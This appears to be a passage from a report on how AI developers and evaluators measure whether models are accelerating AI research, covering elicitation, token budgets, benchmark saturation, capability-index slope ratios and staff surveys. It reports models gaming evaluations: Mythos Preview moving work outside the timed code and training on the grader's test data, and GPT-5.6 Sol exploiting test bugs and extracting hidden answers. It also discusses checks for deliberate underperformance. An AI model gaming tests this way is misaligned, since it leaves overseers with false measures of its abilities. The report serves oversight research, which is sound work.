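1. Can a permitted choice carry a figure across the line? Critics say yes, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 supports them for Anthropic's level, since the line is at two. The range offers much less support for OpenAI's fivefold level, because even the highest of METR's estimates for Anthropic is well short of five. The developers reply that a finding rests on several kinds of evidence, so moving one number need not move the conclusion.

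2. Which way do the choices lean? Critics expect them to lean low, because a low figure avoids obligations. Sceptics point to staff enthusiasm and investors, which push the other way.

3. Do the definitions track the danger? Anthropic's July revision rests on the view that a steady trend is no strong sign of runaway improvement. Cotra gives a reason to worry about steady trends all the same. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each advance takes more work, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep the pace constant. A flat rate of progress could therefore conceal a growing dependence on AI. METR made a related point in its review of the February report. Showing that AI can't replace all researchers does not rule out danger, because progress could become massively faster if AI did all the engineering and experiments while humans only set the direction.

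4. Can outsiders check? METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, which is far more access than outsiders usually get. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Publishing everything would let more people examine the judgement, but they might still disagree about the answer.

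## How hard the model is pushed in testing

When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do the task, but when it fails, the cause may be a short time limit, a poor prompt, a missing tool or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on ability, except where a model cheats or has already seen the answers.

This matters for rule-out tests such as Anthropic's research tasks, because a failure shows that a model lacks a skill only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how testers elicited the result is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

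### What sets the score

Testers have to settle at least six things before they get a number:

- The scaffold. METR mostly uses two. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the best one goes ahead.
- The prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied failed runs and rewrote its prompts to address them.
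- The number of attempts, and whether to report the average or the best.
- The time limit.
- The budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A related limit is the context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once.
- The snapshot, meaning the version of the model saved at a particular point in training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots and counted the highest scores.

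The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model succeeds on one try with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 10% for one try, 41% for five and 96% for thirty. Anthropic ran thirty trials of each research test on Opus 4.6 and in most cases reported the highest score, which makes it harder to rule out a capability. Whether the best of thirty reflects useful ability depends on whether anyone can tell which attempt worked. That is easy when the goal is faster code but much harder when it is a good research idea.

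### One model, two scaffolds

The clearest published example of the scaffold's effect comes from Anthropic's kernel task, which measures how much a model can speed up code. A 200-fold speedup corresponds to eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold speedup to forty. In February 2026, changing only the scaffold, from the standard one to an experimental one, raised Opus 4.6's best result from 190-fold, just below the eight-hour mark, to 427-fold, well above the forty-hour mark.

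| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Highest mark passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Standard | 431× | 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 looks worse at this task than its predecessor with the standard scaffold, but with the experimental scaffold it beats the score that Mythos Preview got two months later on the standard one. Anthropic concluded that there was "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model had abilities its usual software did not bring out.

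Anthropic published both figures in February and printed them side by side in April. It also cited the higher one as a reason its case for ruling out the warning level was weaker than for any previous model. It could have looked safer by reporting only the lower figure, 190-fold, without saying anything false.

However, the choice of scaffold did not change the finding. The model's average score already exceeded the kernel task's 100-fold pass mark, and Anthropic had stopped relying on its automated tests to rule the level out. If the finding had depended on the forty-hour mark, the choice of scaffold would have changed it. The two figures are also best scores on a single task, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference. For newer models, Anthropic's tables give kernel results only on the standard scaffold, so outsiders can't tell whether a similar gap between scaffolds remains.

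### A configuration error and a rushed outside test

Testers can also limit a model by accident. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted models to a context length of 200,000 tokens even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and said that the changes did not affect its earlier determinations. The model's error on the forecasting task fell only from 5.86 to 5.8, still above the 5.3 that Anthropic equates with forty hours of work, and its other scores in the April table match those from February. These tasks probably don't need much context. The same bug could lower scores far more in a test that ran for days.

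An outside group, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. But the evaluation was "severely time constrained", which limited how many experiments the model could run. Anthropic therefore described the results as a lower bound.

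The group blamed the missing fifth insight on both the time limit and faults in the model's research, including poor judgement of its own ideas and too little testing of hypotheses. Because they used only one time limit, they can't separate the two causes. A second run with three times as long would have helped, because if the model still missed the insight, it would more probably lack the skill. The task was also unusually suited to automation, with a clear goal and quick feedback, so the result could overstate how well the model would do on ordinary research while understating what it could do on this problem.

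Calling a result a lower bound is accurate, but a lower bound shows only that a model is at least this capable, so it can't support the claim that the model falls short of a warning level. Anthropic based that claim mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model.

### How much scores rise with more effort

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to twelve models. In the main experiment, every model had the same simple scaffold and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times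 the usual budgets. The models could submit answers repeatedly, but they were told whether each answer was right in only half the runs.

Being able to resubmit raised scores on every benchmark. Larger budgets helped a lot in some areas and hardly at all in others:

- On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.
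- In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.
- In tests on simulated attacks against company and industrial systems, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.
- On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

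The token budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

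This finding suggests that a low budget can do harm even when every model gets the same one. If newer models benefit more from a large budget, a fixed low budget hides part of the acceleration as well as part of the ability. Anthropic avoids some of this in its capability index by using each model's best-scoring setting, though a budget cap inside an individual benchmark would have the same effect.

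A low token budget also cuts models off first on the longest tasks, which are the ones most like real research. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with how long the task takes a person. Models needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

These numbers warrant caution because models in some runs learned when they had the right answer, which researchers working on a new problem seldom do, and because the mathematics benchmark had only twelve problems. However, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tailor scaffolds to each benchmark, so their results are lower bounds too.

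METR found much smaller effects. Many people suspected that its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, held models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared models' time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with each kind of scaffold. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR then raised Opus 4.5's budget with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed.

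One explanation is that companies build these tools for people who check in on the work. With Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan to the last step, realised the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

The results are compatible. METR started from 8 million tokens, more than three times the smaller budget in AISI's cybersecurity comparison, and Opus 4.5 is an older model that may gain less from extra tokens. METR also averaged over a large task suite, where a scaffold's successes and failures partly cancel, while the kernel result came from one task with one measurable goal. Better elicitation can therefore greatly change a single score and leave a broad average almost unchanged. Under-testing is much more likely to hide that a model has reached a warning level if that level depends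 on one threshold in one test than if it depends on many tests together.

### When to stop

Developers can reply that elicitation has no natural end, because someone can always try another scaffold or a larger budget. In an Epoch AI test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier models had. Testers also face a deadline, and even experts may not know how to get the best from a model. Anthropic calls eliciting the greatest possible help with biology research "a challenging and error-prone process".

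More effort doesn't always help either. Anthropic twice asked an early snapshot of Opus 5 to produce thirty designs in a 24-hour protein-design project, once at maximum effort and once at high effort. One run produced seventeen unranked designs and the other produced none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Mythos 5 delivered all thirty. Anthropic also doubts that better elicitation would fix Mythos Preview's main research weaknesses, such as giving wrong answers to direct questions, since several staff had been working on such problems for months.

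A low token budget can also be justified. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its cybersecurity tests while acknowledging that the cap understates what models can do. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate time horizons. The cap also allowed fair comparisons between models, but the resulting scores are poor estimates of the most a model can do.

A stronger reply is that tests at ordinary effort may match real use better, since few people would spend a fortune on one task. The argument holds up well for some dangers. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at different budgets show what attackers with different levels of funding could do. The argument is weaker for AI research, where the users who matter are the developer's own staff. They have a great deal of computing power, unreleased scaffolds and months of practice with the model, so their ordinary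 effort is high by the standards of most tests.

Anthropic's policy suggests a limit on test spending, since its substitution route lets AI cost up to five times as much as the research staff it replaces. Testers could apply the same limit to a single task. If an engineer costs $150 an hour, 40 hours of work cost $6,000, so testers could spend up to $30,000 on having the model do the same job. At an average of $5 per million tokens, that buys 6 billion tokens, 60 times the 100 million that AISI allowed on its longest cybersecurity task. These prices are invented, but test budgets would still fall well short of the limit at quite different prices.

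AISI is working on another stopping rule, a "minimum informative budget". Testers would keep raising the budget until further increases no longer let the model complete harder tasks. A developer that stopped earlier could still publish its score, but would have to state that the score was still rising with the budget.

### Thrift or a wish for a low score

A developer that stops testing early saves money whatever its motive, so a small budget alone is weak evidence that it was trying to keep the reported figure low. What the developer knew when it stopped is more useful evidence. If scores were flat over the last few budget increases, stopping was sensible. If they were still rising towards a warning level, the developer needs a reason for stopping, and a small saving is a poor one when further testing could show that a delay or stronger safeguards are needed. Leaving out a better result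 that already exists saves no money, so publishing the 427-fold speedup counts in Anthropic's favour.

Outsiders could also compare how hard a developer pushes its model in different tests. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports a web-research benchmark score of 83.73% with a single agent and 86.57% with several agents working together. A company that used its best set-up for results that customers see, but a single capped run for results that could trigger an obligation, would need to explain the difference. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It ran its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos Preview at default effort and without the model's built-in thinking mode, though it gave the model a separate tool for thinking. Those tests still showed a striking jump, and Anthropic cited the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for withholding it from general release.

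Mistakes in testing can also show a bias if enough of them push scores in the same direction. The context bug lowered scores, and so did grading errors Anthropic found in an older cybersecurity benchmark, where graders had marked successful answers as wrong. Anthropic corrected and disclosed both. Two errors are too few to show a bias, but errors of this kind are easy to miss, because a run that fails because of a bug looks much like one where the model wasn't good enough. A developer that investigates surprisingly high scores but accepts surprisingly low ones will end up with figures that are too low, even without intending to.

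Outside reviewers have started to ask directly how hard developers push their models in testing. One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether a developer has shown that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers would try. One developer got half marks because it listed techniques such as prompt engineering and fine-tuning but gave no evidence that they were sufficient. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Unlike this review, the checklist depends on the developer answering truthfully.

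## Which tasks and benchmarks are counted

Better elicitation can raise a model's score only on the tasks that testers choose to run. A developer can also change the overall assessment without changing any individual result, by dropping a test that models now pass or changing the mix of benchmarks in an average.

### How the research suite lost its role

Anthropic's research tasks are rule-out tests, so they support a finding that a model falls short only if the model fails them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had passed every four-hour and eight-hour threshold and two of the three forty-hour thresholds. It stopped publishing most results scored between 0 and 1 because recent models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models. It published the other results but said it did not use them in its determination.

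The May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 included no results from these tasks. Anthropic said the tests were no longer "a loadbearing component" of its determinations and that it expected to focus on more direct measures of research acceleration. The June card for Mythos 5 included the results again, as a record for comparison with earlier models.

In July, Anthropic added a harder version of one task, in which the model has to make the training of a small language model run faster. The harder version starts from code that is already well optimised, which leaves less to improve. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were nearly tied on the original version, with speedups of 69.6-fold and 68.5-fold. The harder version separated them, with 8.4-fold for Mythos 5 and 14.2-fold for Opus 5. But in the first results Anthropic published for it, both models passed the fourfold mark, which Anthropic equates with four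 to eight hours of human work, so the harder version was already saturated as a rule-out test.

The choice of task also affects whether Opus 5 looks like an advance over Mythos 5. Opus 5 did better on the harder training task, the kernel task and a robot-control task, but worse on the compiler and forecasting tasks.

In June, Anthropic disclosed a fault in the original training task. The measured speedup depends on the computer's processor, and earlier runs had used whichever type the system happened to assign. Anthropic reran the task for recent models on one fixed processor. Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 30.1-fold to 30.8-fold, but Mythos Preview rose from 42.4-fold to 60.8-fold. Mythos Preview had looked 1.4 times as good as Opus 4.6, and after the correction it looked about twice as good. (The April card had given slightly different figures, 34-fold and 51.9-fold, but these also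 make the gap look smaller than it was.)

This is the third known fault that lowered scores in Anthropic's tests, after the context-length bug and the grading errors. Mythos Preview also got some inflated scores by cheating. In the training task, it moved work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs, and its staff checked every top-scoring run by hand. Checking the top scores is sensible because Anthropic often publishes them, but it catches inflated results more reliably than results lowered by a slow processor.

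### Sound practice or a moved goalpost

The case for retiring the suite is that failing a rule-out test shows a model lacks a capability, but passing doesn't show that it has one, just as passing a basic arithmetic exam doesn't show that someone is ready to be an accountant. Once models pass, the test adds nothing to the finding, and citing it would mislead readers. Anthropic described saturation as the expected outcome for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. By retiring the suite, it also gave up evidence that favoured its own conclusion, because no model has yet reached the forty-hour mark on the compiler task.

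Harder tests are also scarce outside the company. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. Partly because of information from Anthropic, METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

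The objection is that the standard of proof fell as the models improved. While models failed the tests, Anthropic had measurements showing that they were below the level. Once models began to pass, the measurements no longer supported that finding, but Anthropic kept it, relying mainly on staff experience. A critic can fairly ask what result on the suite would have counted as evidence that a model had crossed the level.

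Anthropic handles the same problem differently in biology. It says it is hard to know with full confidence whether recent models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treats them as if they could and applies the matching safeguards. It did not do the same in AI research when it failed to rule the level out. One reason may be that the biology safeguards already exist, so applying them to another model changes little, whereas crossing the AI research level could delay a model. This makes the difference understandable, but it also means Anthropic was less cautious where caution could have held back its own development.

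Anthropic did a better job of retiring benchmarks in cybersecurity than in AI research. When it dropped a saturated cybersecurity benchmark, it added harder ones in the same system card, including tests of whether a model can write complete, working attacks. In AI research, it had added one harder version of an existing task by July, and models passed it immediately. Dropping the old AI research tests was reasonable, but Anthropic did not replace them with tests that models could still fail.

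### One score from many benchmarks

Anthropic uses the capability index to deal with saturation, because the index doesn't depend on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They note that most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, which makes long-term progress hard to track. Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

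The method uses item response theory, a technique that modern IQ tests also use. Epoch AI's version assumes that a model's score follows from this equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$.
- $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.
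- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%.

If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and sharpness values that together fit them best. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks used for different models overlap enough.

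Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130, and the size of a point is set by convention.

Saturated benchmarks also make capability estimates less certain. On the S-shaped curve, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, compared with 0.04 units for going from 50% to 51%. When a model gets nearly everything right, a few lucky or faulty answers can therefore change its estimated capability substantially. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

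Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the index can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve, which researchers chose by convention, and on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at whatever separates current models. Progress could therefore look steady when it was really slowing, if new benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability than old ones, or speeding up, if they cover a wider range. The equation can distinguish these cases only if the assumption about the curves is right.

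Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem, because a model's score on Epoch AI's public index correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. He worries more about the assumption of shared shapes. If he is right, the problem affects Anthropic's warning level as well as its index, because "double the rate of progress" has a clear meaning only if every point represents the same amount of progress. Anthropic can reply that its trend was steady for years before Mythos Preview, so a sharp break from it needs explaining even if the scale is imperfect.

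### The slope ratio step by step

Anthropic uses the index to check whether its models are improving faster than before:

1. It takes each model's score in its best-performing setting.
2. It drops every model that did not beat the previous best, which leaves a short series of record-setters.
3. It chooses one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
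4. It divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

It repeats steps 3 and 4 three times, using each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint.

An invented example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Suppose a company releases record-setting models at months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 21, with scores of 130, 137, 144, 150 and 158. For simplicity, the slopes below use only the first and last score of each segment, not a fitted line.

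| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per month) | Later slope (points per month) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 | 21 ÷ 15 = 1.40 | 1.2 |
| Month 12 | 14 ÷ 12 = 1.17 | 14 ÷ 9 = 1.56 | 1.3 |
| Month 18 | 20 ÷ 18 = 1.11 | 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67 | 2.4 |

The scores are the same in every row. The company can truthfully report that progress is 1.3 times as fast as before if it puts the break at month 12, or 2.4 times as fast if it puts the break at month 18. If its warning level is 2, whether the reported speedup exceeds that level depends only on the choice of breakpoint.

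Both choices are defensible. The late break comes just before the jump, so it is better for spotting a change early, but the slope after it is based on only two models. The ratio would have been 1.2 if the last model had scored 154 instead of 158, and 3.6 if it had scored 162. Anthropic's error margins on recent models are about this wide. The release date also affects the ratio, which would have been 1.8 if Anthropic had released the last model one month later with the same score.

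Anthropic's real figures show the same pattern. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the break hardly changed the earlier pace but more than doubled the later one, because the later period then covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

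The range includes values above and below the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and a company trying to look safe could have published only the 1.86. Anthropic published the whole range and argued separately that AI had not caused the bend, so the choice of breakpoint did not decide the finding in this case.

### Which benchmarks go into the index

Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. It used the benchmarks it already tracked internally, and acknowledged that this is also a selection. A company tends to track the skills it is working on. That focus could make its index rise faster than general ability, or it could leave out skills that matter for AI research, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

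The error margins on Anthropic's index don't account for benchmarks that Anthropic never tracked. Anthropic calculates the margins by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks, so they only measure how much the index changes when some of those benchmarks are left out.

Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to test whether the slope ratio was stable. It reported that these checks confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but concluded in the same system card that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the bend always appears but its size changes. In that case, the results would be good evidence that something had changed but weak evidence about whether the pace had doubled.

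The set of benchmarks also changes between releases. Anthropic used 25 benchmarks for launches before Opus 4.8, 11 for Opus 4.8, 67 for Mythos 5 and 40 for Opus 5. Each time it adds models, it refits the whole index, so the scores of older models shift slightly. Anthropic says these shifts are well within its error margins, and refitting is necessary to keep old and new models on the same scale. But a reader can't simply work out a trend from the scores in successive system cards.

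### Reading later models against the trend

Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview within days and scored lower. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the trend line through its models up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. It treated Opus 4.7 as on trend. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thought this showed that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was larger. Opus 4.8 was also on trend.

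In June, Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic interpreted this as a one-time step up, followed by growth at the old rate. It argued that if Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, the next model should have been even further above the trend line. The scores fit that interpretation, since a gain of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, close to the old pace. But the gain is smaller than the error margin, so the true pace could be well above or below the old one.

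Mythos 5 set a new record and therefore belonged in the slope ratio, but Anthropic did not publish a new ratio in that system card. The invented example shows why one would have been useful. Suppose the next model scores 161 at month 24, a gain of one point a month, slightly below the old pace. With the break still at month 18, the ratio falls from 2.4 to about 1.7. After a one-time jump, the ratio fades like this as ordinary models follow, but it stays high if the acceleration lasts. Publishing the ratio after each record would let outsiders tell which was happening. METR estimates that the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this doesn't show whether the acceleration will last, because that period includes the jump to Mythos Preview.

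In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic did not see this as a further acceleration, but the result weakens the explanation based on size. If only the larger Mythos models could rise above the trend, Opus 5 should have landed on it, as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did.

### Why models that set no record stay out

Anthropic counts only models that advance its frontier in the slope ratio because it wants to know how fast its best capability is improving. Companies often release a cheaper, weaker model after a stronger one, and including it would understate progress by making it seem to slow or reverse. In the invented example, including a model that scored 154 at month 22 would cut the late-break ratio from 2.4 to 0.9.

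The rule still leaves room for judgement. According to the April description of the method, a model counts if it raises the record, but Anthropic left out Opus 5, which had nominally raised it by 0.8 points.

The classification has a larger effect on how closely Anthropic examines a model. Because Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview on the index, Anthropic applied its April conclusions to Opus 4.8 without running a new staff survey. This saves work and makes sense if the stronger model really was below the level. But a mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to every weaker model that followed, and a score from only 11 benchmarks helped decide whether Opus 4.8 needed a full assessment. Anthropic did check the conclusion by reviewing about 5,600 sessions of work with Opus 4.8 for failures.

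### How to count runs in which a model cheats

Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% if the testers discard the five runs with cheating. By METR's 50% time horizon, these tasks are too long for the model under the first rule and short enough under the other two.

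METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimate of the time horizon changed enormously with the scoring rule:

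| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding loopholes. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two groups could get different time horizons from the same model and tasks without either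 making a mistake.

The standard rule gives a result roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A developer that published only the 11.3 hours could truthfully say it had followed METR's usual method, and readers would think the model was several months behind the frontier. METR already used the rule, so it did not choose it to make this model look weaker. It published all three results and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

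## Staff surveys and officials' judgement once the tests run out

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the test scores Anthropic had set as the limit for ruling out its warning level, so the tests could no longer settle whether the model had reached that level. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. It said it might build longer tests but might also have to depend more on expert judgement.

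The level in force that month covered models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic asked the 16 whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for one within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five answered something other than "unlikely", so Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February summarized the survey as finding that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

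That summary was wrong about one of the five, who never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but doesn't mean the respondent answered no. METR suggested a more accurate summary, saying that one participant did not answer directly and that after the follow-up the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

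### How the survey could produce a low answer

METR's other criticisms, published in May, concern choices that Anthropic was free to make. The most serious is that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought the replacement likely. Yet a 40% chance of crossing a warning level within three months is alarming. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

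Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. For example, suppose four of the 16 believe that the model meets the threshold, but one of them misreads the question and answers "unlikely", while two of the other twelve misread it the opposite way. The first count is five. Following up with those five removes the two mistaken answers and leaves three, because nobody contacts the fourth believer. Following up with all 16 would have produced the correct count of four.

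METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. From what Anthropic shared, METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of them.

The wording may have influenced answers before any follow-up. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety standard that a positive finding would have pointed to. The opening line called the survey one of the main inputs for ruling that standard out or in. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the purpose, but it thought the title and label could nudge them towards understating the model's capabilities. It rated this, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues.

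The sample size matters more if the few dissenters are the best informed. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them almost one time in five. The answers also don't all deserve equal weight, because one person who has spent weeks building tools around a model may know more about its limits than fifteen who use it for routine code. METR therefore asked Anthropic to report what access respondents had to the model and for how long, and also to survey more people and use neutral wording.

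METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Private material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped persuade it. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use in February, so it had less reason for confidence when it reached its conclusion than METR had in May.

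### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic ran a similar survey for its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Eighteen people took part, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it even odds of doing so within three months. Anthropic did not follow up this time.

| | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) |
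|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| First answers at odds with "unlikely" | 5 | 5 |
| Follow-up | Those five only | None |
| Such answers in the published result | 0 | 5 |

The share of such first answers was 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was much stronger on almost every test. The wording of the two surveys may have differed, and both samples were small. Staff may also raise their standards as models improve, so that each new model seems about equally far from a competent colleague. Whatever the reason, a survey whose results barely change after a jump that large is a poor way to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

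The published counts of zero and five differ because of the follow-up. Some of the five people in April may also have misunderstood the question, and a conversation might have changed their answers. Leaving their answers unchanged was still more informative, because readers could see the disagreement. Contacting everyone and publishing their first and revised answers side by side would be better.

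The April answers also mattered less, because by then Anthropic had replaced the entry-level threshold with one about substituting for all its research staff or doubling the pace of progress. In February, a clear yes from the staff would have been close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. In April, a model could replace every junior researcher and still fall short if it couldn't replace the senior ones and the pace had not doubled. The change made unfavourable answers easier to publish, and it meant that the survey question no longer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold.

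Another reason to doubt a financial motive for the low February count is that Anthropic had already committed to the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 whatever it found.

### The officer's judgement

Anthropic's finding on Mythos Preview depended on the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgement, because the tests were saturated and the staff were divided. The company acknowledged that the basis for such a judgement is hard to make clear to outsiders.

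A team called Takeoff Intel assessed Opus 4.6's research skills, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the resulting report before the officer and the chief executive made the decision. The procedure guards against one person's blind spots, but everyone involved works for the company, and the public sees little of the criticism.

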